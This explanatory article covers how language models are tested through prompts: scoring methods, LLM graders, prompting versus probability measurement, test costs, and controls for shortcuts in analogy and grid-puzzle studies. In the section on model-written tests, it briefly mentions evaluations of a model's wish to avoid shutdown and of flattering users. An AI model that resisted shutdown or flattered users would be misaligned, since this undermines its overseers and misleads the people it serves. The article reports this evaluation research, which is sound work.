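| Divided by baseline | Yes 0.83, Not necessarily 1.08: **right** | Yes 1.11, Not necessarily 0.90: **right** |

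The model accepts both hypotheses when answers are scored by total probability, just as it would if it used the shortcut that HANS tests for, and rejects both when they are scored by the average. Only the third method shows that the model does distinguish between them, because "Yes" is more probable for the valid hypothesis and "Not necessarily" for the invalid one. A researcher who tested only the first pair also couldn't tell that the average had produced the right answer for a bad reason.

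Real results vary with the scoring method too. The next table shows the accuracy Holtzman and colleagues measured for the largest GPT-3 model on four tests, with no examples in the prompt.

| Test | Total probability | Average per token | Divided by baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| ARC Easy (science questions) | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |
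| RTE (entailment) | 56.0% | 56.0% | 64.3% |

Dividing by the baseline gave the best result on most of the tests but the worst on ARC Easy and HellaSwag. On RTE, the total and the average give the same result because the answers are equally long. The model was the same in every case, so these differences come from the scoring, and a reported accuracy means little unless the researchers also say how they scored the answers.

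According to *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), competing wordings can change the result only if the total probability of all unlisted answers is at least as large as the gap between the top two listed ones. In the invented example with "The actor danced", the gap is 8.4 percentage points and other answers have 48.4%, so a wording such as "No" might have taken enough probability to change the result. Listing the options in the prompt usually leaves much less probability for other answers. Lettered options, as in MMLU, also make all the answers equally long. But the model then has to connect each letter with its option, and it may favour a particular letter or position, so careful testers repeat each question with the options in a different order.

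### Grading what the model writes

The third approach is to let the model write an answer and then grade the text. Only this approach can grade an explanation, a proof or a program. It also lets the model reason before answering.

The easiest way to grade answers is with a fixed rule. Brown and colleagues used exact matches for some tasks and measures of word overlap for others. For UnifiedQA, Hendrycks and colleagues took whichever option shared the most tokens with the model's answer. Such rules are easy to repeat but can mark a good answer wrong. If the model responds to the HANS pair with "No, only the doctor danced", a rule that requires "Not necessarily" will reject it. A rule that checks for "yes" or "no" will accept it, but will also accept the wrong answer "There is no doubt that the actor danced".

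People can grade such answers easily, but they are slow and may disagree about harder ones. Many researchers therefore give the question and answer to another language model, often with a reference answer or a list of criteria, and ask it for a verdict. Grading is then also a language-based task, and the grader can fail at it. A grader that uses the same shortcut as the model being tested would approve the wrong answer "Yes, the actor danced". A reference answer makes this less likely.

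Some of the error can be corrected. Suppose that a grader accepts a fraction s of right answers and a fraction f of wrong ones. If the model's true accuracy is a, the grader will report

r = s·a + f·(1 − a), so a = (r − f) / (s − f)

With s = 0.95 and f = 0.10, a model that is right 80% of the time would score 78%, and one that is right 20% of the time would score 27%. Researchers can estimate s and f by having people grade a sample of the same answers. They should do this separately for each model they compare, because a grader that tends to mark long or confident answers correct will make more mistakes with some models than with others.

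### Asking a model or measuring it

Prompting made it possible to ask a model about language instead of measuring the probability it assigned to a sentence. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, tested whether the two methods give the same result. For "The keys to the cabinet", the direct method compares the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word. The prompted method quotes the phrase, asks which word is most likely to come next, and compares the probabilities of the same two words after the question. A model that did the prompted task perfectly would give identical results with both methods. But the prompt also tests whether the model can report on its own predictions, which Hu and Levy call metalinguistic judgement.

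They ran four experiments on six models. Three were versions of Flan-T5, an instruction-trained model from Google, with 80 million to 3 billion weights. The others were OpenAI's text-curie-001, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Each experiment compared the direct method with three kinds of prompt, none of which included examples.

| Experiment | What the model had to do | Items |
|---|---|---|
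| 1 | Predict the last word of a sentence | 384 simple facts and 222 news items |
| 2 | Choose the more plausible last word, such as "arrow" or "interview" after "The archer released the" | 395 pairs |
| 3a | Judge separately whether each sentence of a pair is good English | 735 pairs |
| 3b | Choose the better sentence when shown both | The same 735 pairs |

The direct method nearly always did at least as well as the prompts. One of the few exceptions was the smallest Flan-T5, which predicted last words best when the prompt told it to act as a writing assistant. The results of the two methods correlated less strongly as the task or prompt moved further from predicting the next word. Every model that did better than chance on the grammar prompts improved when given both sentences together.

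Hu and Levy concluded that failing a prompted test does not prove that a model lacks the linguistic knowledge being tested. Other researchers had used prompts to conclude that models lacked such knowledge, in one case after asking ChatGPT to compare two English sentences. Linguists distinguish competence (what a speaker knows) from performance (what the speaker does on a particular occasion). Hu and Levy suggested that a model's probabilities are closer to its competence and its responses to prompts are closer to its performance.

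The comparison was fairer in some of the four experiments than in others. In 3a, the direct method only had to rank two sentences, while the prompted model had to answer yes or no correctly for each one. A model that answered yes to everything could still have ranked every pair correctly. Experiment 3b was fairer because both methods chose between the same two sentences. But when Hu and Levy ran it on text-davinci-003 in Mandarin Chinese, the direct method got about 60% right and the prompts about 80%. They suggest that a model made mainly for English may have needed more Chinese text to score Chinese sentences well. The study also left out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI did not provide their token probabilities.

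Later work has not produced a simple rule. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) extended the comparison to instruction-trained models in their usual chat format. In one prompt, it asked models which of two sentences they themselves would be more likely to produce, and it concluded that they fail at this kind of introspection.

*Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for a different ability, making scalar inferences such as understanding "some" to mean "not all". Prompts gave higher accuracy than direct probabilities in nearly all models and settings. However, the prompts may not have measured the ability better. The study defined accuracy as the proportion of "true" responses over all the items, so a model that tended to answer "true" regardless of the item would also have scored well.

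Some questions can't be answered by measuring token probabilities directly. If a sentence mentions John and Bill and continues with "he", the probability of "he" is the same whichever man it refers to. *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility* (2025) therefore used prompts to find out how models interpreted such pronouns. Researchers still use token probabilities where they fit the question. *Production and Perception in LLMs* (2026), for example, cites Hu and Levy's results as a reason to do so.

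Models that reason in writing before they answer complicate the comparison. Their probability of giving answer a depends on all the reasoning r that they might write first:

P(a | x) = Σᵣ P(r | x)·P(a | x, r)

Researchers can't add up every possible piece of reasoning, so they have to estimate the total from a sample. Measuring the probability of an answer straight after the question tests the model without the reasoning it would normally do.

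### When the provider withholds probabilities

OpenAI stopped letting gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct users choose which tokens to get probabilities for two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper. Researchers who can see only a model's text cannot repeat the direct measurements of probability. If a provider still reports probabilities for the few most likely tokens, researchers can often compare the probabilities of "A" and "B", but not those of two whole sentences.

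They can still estimate the probabilities of short answers by asking the same question many times and counting the responses, provided that the service samples from the model's unaltered probabilities. In the invented HANS example, "Yes" had a probability of 30% and "Not necessarily" 21.6%. With 100 responses, the counts would put the two answers in the wrong order about one time in ten, but with 1,000 this would almost never happen. Counting is impractical for whole sentences. A model would write a sentence of ten tokens, each with a probability of 10%, about once in ten billion attempts.

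Forced choices and graded answers need only a model's written output, so they work with any model that responds to prompts. Researchers can also ask a model how confident it is, but its reply is another prompted judgement and need not match its probabilities. To measure probabilities directly, Hu and Levy recommend using models that anyone can download and run. The results apply to those models, and a closed model that gives the same written answers may have different probabilities.

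## Why prompt-based tests spread

When McCoy and colleagues tested BERT on HANS in 2019, they first had to train it to judge sentence pairs. Three years later, the developers of MT-NLG, a language model with 530 billion weights, put the same pairs into a prompt and checked whether the model answered "True" or "False". One advantage they mention in their paper, *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022), is that they needed no dataset for the task and had no separate fine-tuned model to maintain.

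### Doing without a training set

Prompt-based tests can require much less labelled data. At one minute per pair, writing and labelling BERT's roughly 393,000 training pairs would take one person about 6,500 hours, or more than three years of full-time work. Few researchers could spend that long testing one hypothesis about a shortcut. McCoy and colleagues could test theirs because somebody else had already built the training set.

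A test without a training set can also be very small. Of the benchmarks for which Bean and colleagues recorded this, 275 had only a test set and 147 came with training examples.

The MT-NLG results show that a prompt still needs some preparation. With no examples in the prompt, the model assigned an average of only 70% of the probability to the two permitted answers. Two examples raised this to 100%, and accuracy was 70.2%. Accuracy rose to 73% when both examples were pairs in which the first sentence entailed the second, and to 78.6% when the developers used more examples and moved the threshold between the two answers. GPT-2 never did significantly better than guessing, however many examples it received.

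The developers also found that examples helped much more when they came from the same HANS templates as the pair being tested. They excluded these examples from their main results and concluded that in-context learning does not automatically solve the problem of narrow training data. Prompting used only a handful of labelled pairs instead of hundreds of thousands, but the choice of pairs now affected the score.

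### The price of 30,000 prompts

HANS has 30,000 items. "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced" come to about 11 tokens with their full stops, and most pairs probably have between 10 and 20. With a question and some formatting, a prompt might have 60 tokens, and a one-word answer might use 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for one of the strongest models available in late 2026, gives a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The cost in dollars is therefore

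(8 × input tokens + 40 × output tokens) / 1,000,000

The table applies this to three ways of running the test. It assumes that each worked example adds 40 tokens to the prompt.

| Version of the test | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-word answer, no examples | 1.8 million | 0.15 million | $20.40 |
| One-word answer, two examples | 4.2 million | 0.15 million | $39.60 |
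| 200 tokens of reasoning before the answer | 1.8 million | 6.15 million | $260.40 |

These are rough estimates, but even if the token counts were twice as high, the simplest version would cost about $41. Batch processing could lower the cost, and it suits a test because nobody is waiting for each answer. In an Anthropic price list for slightly older models, it costs half the standard rate. A researcher could first try the idea on 100 items from each of the 30 templates for about $2, which would give the accuracy on each template to within about 10 percentage points.

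The Animal-AI study of object permanence shows how much work a test in a simulated environment can take. It has 4,202 tasks, so checking each for one minute would take 70 hours, and its ten networks trained for between 20 million and 100 million steps altogether. Even after long training, a network may not learn the task. *Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners* cites a finding that reward-trained networks, which can beat people at Go and chess, did no better than chance in a standard maze for laboratory animals.

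This comparison understates the cost of prompt-based testing, because the $20 covers only the answers. McCoy and colleagues had already written the templates, chosen the vocabulary and recruited people for comparison. Animal-AI is also reusable, so later researchers do not have to rebuild it. The bigger difference is in the cost of testing another system, since a new reward-trained network needs its own training run, while a new language model needs only another 30,000 prompts.

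### The same questions for any model

In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) tested GPT-3, a model they could not download. They sent prompts through OpenAI's public programming interface, which lets a customer's software send text to a model and receive the reply. They set the model's "temperature", which controls how random its answers are, to zero.

The interface offered GPT-3 in four sizes, so Binz and Schulz could give all four the same test. In one experiment, the models chose between two gambles in each of more than 13,000 problems. The researchers scored each choice by its regret, the expected value of the better gamble minus that of the chosen one. For example, turning down a 50% chance of $10 for a certain $4 has a regret of $1. Only the largest model did better than chance, and it still did worse than people.

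Hagendorff and colleagues argue for studying behaviour because researchers outside the companies can test models whose workings are secret, and because the methods still work as models grow. *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* shows how little it matters in practice whether a model is open or closed. In March and April 2024, the researchers gave five learning tasks to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are closed, and to Llama 2 and Mixtral, which anyone can download. They used all four through online interfaces, so they did not have to run even the open models on their own computers.

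However, the same prompt may not be equally fair to every model. On HANS, only the largest and most thoroughly trained models benefited from more than a few examples. MT-NLG's developers suspected that additional examples interfered with the weaker models' predictions. Giving every model ten examples could therefore exaggerate the differences between them.

### Experiments borrowed from psychology

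Psychologists had already published thousands of experiments that consist of a short text and a question. Binz and Schulz began with 12 of these. In the Linda problem, people read about an outspoken, politically active woman and decide whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also an active feminist. Many people choose the second option, as GPT-3 did, although it cannot be more likely than the first. GPT-3 also gave the obvious but wrong answer to all three questions of the Cognitive Reflection Test. For example, if 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes, how long would 100 machines take to make 100 widgets? The obvious answer is 100 minutes, but the correct answer is 5 minutes.

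GPT-3 got six of the 12 problems right. Binz and Schulz classed all 12 answers as ones that a person might give, but this was an easy standard to meet because both the right answer and the usual mistake counted. Small changes to a problem could also change GPT-3's answer. In a well-known logic puzzle, it correctly chose to turn over the cards showing A and 7, but when the researchers listed the same four cards in a different order, it chose A and K.

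They suspected that GPT-3 had seen the famous problems in its training text, so they also ran experiments in which a program wrote a new prompt for every trial. The table summarises the four experiments.

| Experiment | GPT-3 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two described gambles | Better than chance; showed three of six known biases | Better than GPT-3 |
| Learning which of two slot machines pays more | Average regret 2.72 | Average regret 3.24 |
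| Choosing a spaceship to reach a planet with treasure | Appeared to plan ahead | Mixed planning and habit |
| Predicting which substances a wine cask contains | Ignored which substance caused which | Took the causes into account |

The second experiment shows why these designs are more informative than a score. GPT-3 lost less than people on average, but it did not explore the way they do. People are more likely to try the machine they know less about when they have six choices left than when they have one, because they can use what they learn. The number of choices left did not affect GPT-3 in this way.

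The spaceship experiment separates planning from habit. The player chooses between two ships, each of which reaches its usual planet 70% of the time and otherwise lands on the other one. Suppose a ship lands on the wrong planet and finds treasure there. A player acting out of habit would choose the same ship again because it led to a reward, but a player who planned would switch to the ship that usually goes to that planet. In 200 simulated games, GPT-3 became less likely to repeat its choice after finding treasure this way, as a planner would. But it had failed the Cognitive Reflection Test, which also rewards thinking past the first answer, so Binz and Schulz were cautious about whether it deliberates.

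In one set of four experiments, researchers could compare GPT-3 with people by using results that others had already published. Borrowing an experiment saves the work of inventing a task and finding participants, though the experiment may not measure the same ability in a model as in a person.

The ease of borrowing also influences what researchers test. Hagendorff and colleagues point out that experiments on movement or pupil size need a body, while purely verbal ones transfer easily. Many researchers have studied whether models make the same errors of judgement as people, partly because the questions were already in words.

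### Who can write a test

BIG-Bench, published in 2022, is the best-known example of a prompt-based test with many contributors. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, 450 authors from 132 institutions contributed its 204 tasks, which range from physics and logic puzzles to tests of social bias. Ni, Chen and colleagues (2025) put the number at 442 in *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks*. Human experts also attempted the tasks, which provided a standard for comparison.

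BIG-Bench suggests that tasks had become easy to contribute. It is weaker evidence that non-programmers were writing tests, because many of its authors came from OpenAI, Google and the wider software community. Its tasks went out of date quickly. Researchers picked out 23 on which no model had beaten the average human rater and called them BIG-Bench Hard. By 2025 the best models had near-perfect scores on many of these, and *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) replaced each of the 23 with a harder task testing a similar ability.

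An experimenter can change the conditions of a prompt-based test by adding one sentence. *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* reports the effect of adding "Let's use algebra to solve this problem" to questions of the Cognitive Reflection type. A version of GPT-3 then wrote out its reasoning every time, which it had never done before, and its correct answers rose from 5% to 28%. The obvious wrong answers fell from 80% to 29%, but unusual wrong answers rose from 15% to 43%. The paper also reports the reverse test, in which ChatGPT was told to give the shortest possible answer and not explain its reasoning. The share of answers in which the GPT-3.5 version reasoned in writing fell from 97% to zero.

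Sending thousands of prompts to several models and recording the answers usually takes programming. Duan, Li and Cai (2024) say in *MacBehaviour* that many psychologists found this difficult, especially because each company's interface works differently. They wrote a package for R, a programming language for statistics, that can run experiments on more than 60 models. The researcher prepares a spreadsheet with one row per item, giving the prompt, the experimental condition and the conversation it belongs to. A few standard commands then load the spreadsheet, send the prompts and save the answers.

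In one example, Duan and colleagues test whether a model guesses a person's gender from the sound of an invented name. The model completes sentences such as "Although Pelcra was sick …" and "Although Pelcrad was sick …", and the researcher checks whether it continues with "she" or "he". English speakers tend to treat names that end in a vowel as female, and the three models they tested did the same.

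A researcher using the spreadsheet must also decide whether to put all the items in one conversation or start a new conversation for each. The model's input includes its earlier answers only if the items share a conversation, much as a person in an experiment remembers the earlier questions. Duan and colleagues complain that researchers do this differently and often fail to report it, which makes their results hard to compare.

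### When models write the tests

Researchers can also ask a language model to write the test. Of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed, 31.2% included items generated by language models, while 43.3% included new items written by hand and 42.6% reused items from existing benchmarks. These figures overlap because many benchmarks had several sources.

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues used language models to write 154 datasets of test questions on topics such as political views and the wish to avoid being shut down. People who checked the items rated them as highly relevant and agreed with 90% to 100% of the labels. High agreement shows that the items are clear and the labels sensible, but a model may still write many similar questions and miss situations that a person would have thought of. Bean and colleagues recommend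 checking the quality and relevance of every item, especially in large or automatically generated datasets.

Anthropic's Petri, released in October 2025, also uses a model to ask the questions. A researcher describes a situation in a few sentences. An auditor model then plays the user and invents the results of any tools, while the model being tested responds over many turns. A third model reads the conversation and scores it. Bloom, which Anthropic released two months later, starts from a description of a behaviour, such as flattering the user, and uses models to invent the situations as well.

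With these tools, the researcher only has to write a description and read the results. The tools can also adapt a test to the model's answers, which a fixed list of prompts cannot do. But the auditor and the judge are language models too, so a weakness they share with the model under test could go unnoticed.

### How common the method became

Hagendorff and colleagues call language-based tests the most widely used kind in current research on the behaviour of language models, but they give no count. The closest to one comes from the review by Bean and colleagues, in which reviewers classed 422 benchmarks as ones that anyone could score from a model's outputs alone, and only 32 as needing access to the model itself, for example to its token probabilities. Research mentioning benchmarks also grew rapidly. A search of leading conferences for papers mentioning both benchmarks and language models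 found 2,189 published between 2018 and 2024, only 14 of them from the first two years.

Because the reviewers searched for benchmarks, these numbers don't measure how often researchers studied models in other ways. Calderon and Reichart examined 2,009 papers that tried to explain how language systems work. They used a language model to classify the papers by method. When one of them checked a sample of 100 by hand, more than 90% of the model's labels were right. The table shows the share of papers from 2023 and 2024 that used each of four methods, inside and outside natural language processing (NLP).

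| Method | NLP, other systems | NLP, LLMs | Other fields, other systems | Other fields, LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system's own explanation in words | 10.9% | 30.8% | 6.2% | 48.7% |
| Tracing the internal computation | 10.6% | 15.2% | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Probing classifiers | 11.4% | 10.6% | 6.9% | 3.5% |
| Diagnostic datasets | 3.7% | 4.8% | 1.2% | 1.7% |

The biggest change is in the first row. Outside NLP, nearly half of the papers on LLMs used the model's own explanation of its answer, and Calderon and Reichart attribute this partly to how easy such explanations are to get by prompting. But asking a model to explain its answer is not a diagnostic test, and they warn that the explanation may not reflect how the model reached that answer. Diagnostic datasets became only slightly more common. The table is strong evidence that researchers turned to prompts, but much weaker evidence that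 they used them for carefully designed experiments.

### Other explanations

Competition for attention can explain why there are so many tests, and perhaps why some are poor, but it doesn't explain why they use prompts, because researchers could also compete for high scores with fine-tuned models. GLUE had a public leaderboard in 2018, when developers still fine-tuned a model for each task. Researchers did have an incentive to publish scores quickly, since a new model attracts attention for only a few months, and some of the benchmarks look hurried. Only 16% of those in Bean and colleagues' review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and 12.3% took all their items from whatever dataset was readily available. In *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators*, Lin (2025) says that psychologists adopted language models faster than they developed methods for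 using them, and repeats other critics' name for careless research of this kind, "GPTology".

The secrecy of the leading models better explains some of the research. Binz and Schulz could not have examined GPT-3's weights. But if secrecy were the main cause, people with full access to a model should have used prompts less. MT-NLG's developers had all the weights and still tested the model on HANS with a prompt. *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* likewise gave open and closed models the same prompts.

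Methods for reading a model's internal states were also immature. Hagendorff and colleagues argue that researchers often do not know enough about the internal workings to predict complex behaviour, and even in 2025 tracing the computation for one short prompt took hours. This probably pushed some researchers towards prompts. But Calderon and Reichart found that tracing the internal computation was more common in NLP papers on LLMs than in those on other systems, so specialists were taking up both approaches at once.

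Outside NLP, 2.5% of papers on other systems traced the internal computation, compared with 2.6% for LLMs. Many of those other systems were open, so secrecy can hardly explain why so few papers did this. Calderon and Reichart suggest that people who use these systems without developing them care less about the internal parts and prefer methods with easy-to-use software. Prompts may have replaced very little for psychologists and doctors, because most of them had never examined a network's internal states.

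Apart from saving effort, prompts test a model in roughly the way people will use it, which is by writing to it. Ni and colleagues make this point about benchmarks that give a model few or no examples. It applies better to chatbots than to models that spend hours working with tools, because a written question may resemble only the first minute of that work.

The causes are hard to separate because they arrived together. GPT-3 was the first widely known model that could do many tasks from a prompt, and it was also closed and available for a fee. Open models that follow instructions provide the best comparison, since researchers can fine-tune them, examine their weights or prompt them. Many researchers still choose to prompt them, which suggests that low cost and ease of use would have made the method popular even if every company had published its weights.

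## What a right or wrong answer shows

Prompts made tests of language models quick to write, but they did not make the answers easier to interpret. Testers usually infer from correct answers that a model has the ability being tested, and from wrong answers that it does not. Either inference can be wrong, because a model can reach the right answer by some other means, or have the ability but fail because of something else in the task.

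### Clever Hans

The best-known warning about correct answers is the story of Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed able to do arithmetic, read a clock and identify the composer of a piece of music. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, retells it in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, which is based on her 2025 lecture at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. Hans answered by tapping a hoof. Observers suspected that his trainer was signalling to him, but Hans could still answer when the trainer was away, and an official study in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine.

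The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then tried other conditions. Hans failed when he could not see the questioner's face or when the questioner did not know the answer. He had learned to watch people's expressions and stop tapping when they changed. The questioners gave this signal without meaning to, and Pfungst could not suppress it when he tried.

A control of this kind is a condition in which the ability and some other explanation predict different answers. Sending the trainer away was a control too, but it only ruled out deliberate signals from one man. The difference a control makes can be written as odds, where A is the ability and S is the suspected shortcut:

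P(A | answer) / P(S | answer) = [P(A) / P(S)] × [P(answer | A) / P(answer | S)]

Suppose a horse that can add and a horse that reads faces are both right 95% of the time when the questioner knows the answer. The last ratio is then 1, so a hundred more correct answers would not change the odds. When the questioner does not know the answer, the horse that can add is still right 95% of the time, but the horse that reads faces is right perhaps 10% of the time. One correct answer then multiplies the odds in favour of arithmetic by 9.5, and one wrong answer divides them by 18.

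### Analogies in a scrambled alphabet

A dispute about GPT-3 followed a similar course. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) gave the model and a group of American university students four kinds of analogy problem. In one kind, the letters "a b c d" change to "a b c e", and the solver has to change "i j k l" in the same way. Most people answer "i j k m". In another, the solver fills in the last cell of a three-by-three grid of digits. The researchers invented this format so that the problems could not have been in the training data.

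GPT-3 did better on average than the students on both the grid problems and the letter problems, although the best student solved every grid. It also tended to make more errors on the types of problem that the students found difficult. Across types of letter problem, its accuracy and the students' had a correlation of 0.7. Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had acquired a general ability to solve analogy problems without training on them.

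Another possible explanation is that GPT-3 had seen the alphabet, and puzzles about it, many times. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu and colleagues had described a general way to test for this. They changed a usually unstated assumption of a task, for example by asking for sums in base 9, where 7 + 5 is written 13. A model with a general method should do about as well on these "counterfactual tasks" as on the ordinary versions, while one whose method depends on the usual conditions should do worse. The models they tested mostly did better than chance on the counterfactual tasks but worse than on the ordinary versions.

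Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, applied the idea to letter analogies and found that GPT-3's accuracy fell on most types of problem, while people's remained high. GPT-3's accuracy held up on one type, in which the solver only has to delete a repeated letter, without needing to know the order of the alphabet.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024) present the fullest version of the test in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They added a sentence to the prompt that told the model to use a fictional alphabet and listed its letters in order. In one alphabet, "b" and "u" are swapped, so "b" comes after "t". Replacing the last letter of "q r s t" with the next letter then gives "q r s b", but a solver who uses the ordinary alphabet will answer "q r s u". Other alphabets had up to 20 letters moved or used symbols instead of letters. Lewis and Mitchell included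 the same sentence with the ordinary alphabet, so its presence could not explain a difference in scores.

On the simplest problems, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse with the altered ones, especially the symbols. Averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%. The models had generally understood the instruction, because the researchers had checked that they could usually name the letter before or after a given one in a fictional alphabet. The contrast was weaker on harder problems, where everyone did badly. People averaged only 36% on problems with one more complication, such as a reversed sequence.

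### Is counting part of the analogy?

Webb and colleagues replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024). They argued that a scrambled alphabet requires working out each letter's position in a list, and that language models are known to be bad at counting. GPT-4 might therefore be capable of the analogy but get the positions wrong. To test this, they gave the problems to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run short programs, which it used to look up the positions.

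This version of GPT-4 did about as well as people. Judging by the published counts of its errors, it solved 40 of 60 problems in which letters moved by one place and 30 of 60 harder ones in which they moved by two. People averaged 51.5% on the harder problems. The most telling exception was one type of problem in which GPT-4 got nine out of ten wrong. On those nine, it had not used a program to measure the gap between the letters.

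However, the two versions differed in more than the ability to count. Ordinary GPT-4 was prompted to give only the answer, while the version with programs usually wrote out long reasoning first. Some of the improvement may have come from this written reasoning.

Two later results are also hard to explain by counting. Lewis and Mitchell returned to the grids of digits and moved the empty cell from the bottom right corner to a random position. People's accuracy was 72% on the original grids and 77% on the new ones. GPT-4's fell from 81% to 48%, although it correctly located the empty cell in all nine versions of a simple grid. Replacing the digits with symbols barely changed accuracy for people or GPT-4. The original layout may have suited a language model because the missing entry came last, and language models are trained to continue text.

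The other result comes from *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues, 2024), which tested 62 adults, 42 children aged seven to nine, and four leading models of the time on simple letter analogies, first in the Latin alphabet, then in Greek, and then in an invented list of symbols.

| Solver | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
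| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

Stevenson and colleagues also asked the models which letter or symbol came one or two places before or after another. Llama did badly at this with the symbols, so trouble with counting may well explain its low score there. But Claude counted about equally well in all three alphabets and still got worse at the analogies. These models could write at most ten tokens per answer, so the experiment shows little about how well they could have done if allowed to write out their reasoning.

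Newer models have made part of the argument obsolete. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave the scrambled-alphabet problems to five recent models. GPT-5.4 solved 99% of those with a gap of one place and 97% of those with a gap of two. Kimi K3 solved 91% and 85%, but GLM-5.3 solved only 59% and 30%. The best models can clearly do the task, but results vary too much between models to say that language models in general can or cannot do it. The original claim about GPT-3 still fails, because that model's success depended on familiar material more than people's did.

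### The right grid for an unintended reason

With letter analogies, a researcher has to guess a model's method from its pattern of errors. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked for the method as well as the answer. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about simple ideas such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

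The researchers tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, giving each grid as an array of numbers that stood for colours. People saw the puzzles as pictures. By the share of grids they got right, o3 at its best did at least as well as people, scoring 77% to their 73%.

In one puzzle, the answer is whatever colour lies in the middle. The researchers had assigned each colour a number, and Claude's stated rule was to find the numbers that occur least often, sort them and take the second smallest. This rule fits the examples and happened to give the right answer, but it depends on how the colours were numbered. Renumbering them would leave the puzzle unchanged for a person but could break Claude's rule.

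According to Mitchell, who took part in the study, the models stated the intended rule for about 70% of the grids they got right, compared with about 90% for people. Beger and colleagues report that about 27% of o3's and Gemini's correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with 19% of Claude's and 7% of people's. Another 19% or so of the people's rules were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those had also been unintended, people would have done no better than o3. That is unlikely, but the unclassified rules make the size of the gap uncertain.

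The comparison also favoured people in one respect, since they saw colours and so could not be misled by code numbers. Nobody has tested people on the numerical version. Beger and colleagues reply that earlier claims about humanlike reasoning in models rested on that version, so that version needs checking. They found that over 90% of the grids they examined matched the accompanying rule, though this does not prove that the model used the rule. When they ran 48 puzzles three times, however, a model's rule fell into the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases.

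### Asking again in other words

Besides controls like these, which change something a suspected shortcut depends on, testers can change details that should not affect the answer, such as the order of the options. Lewis and Mitchell noticed that in the original study GPT-4 had chosen the better of two analogous stories 89% of the time (16 of 18) when that story came first and 61% of the time (11 of 18) when it came second. The Science News article *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* describes a test of 11 models in which changing the order of the options in a benchmark such as MMLU could affect performance.

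Irrelevant details can have a similar effect. Mitchell's essay *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026) quotes a problem about a boy who picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but a solver who assumes the detail about size matters will subtract 5 and say 185. Researchers from Apple found that every model they tested did substantially worse on problems with irrelevant details like this.

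Those results are from older models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of recent ones. The exam has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, and those within a family require the same skill but differ in names, order or layout. Each of 18 models answered every question six times.

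If a model is right c times out of six, the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Five correct answers out of six would give a model 83% on an ordinary benchmark, but only 5/15, or 33%, by this measure. The score for a family multiplies the results for its four questions, so it is the chance of 16 correct answers in a row. The table shows four of the models.

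| Model | One try | Same question, four tries | Four versions, four tries each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% on the strictest measure, which fails a model on a question if it makes one mistake in 16 tries. Some decline is inevitable under that rule. If Astra's mistakes had been random, it would have got all 16 tries right on only about 70% of questions. It did much better because it tended to get the same few questions wrong every time. Luna, by contrast, often changed its answer from one try to the next.

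Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong, so these scores do not describe everyday use. The scores also do not show that people are more consistent than models. People got 91% of the original questions right on one try, after the researchers had removed those that too many people failed, but the researchers did not test people on the variants or ask them any question twice.

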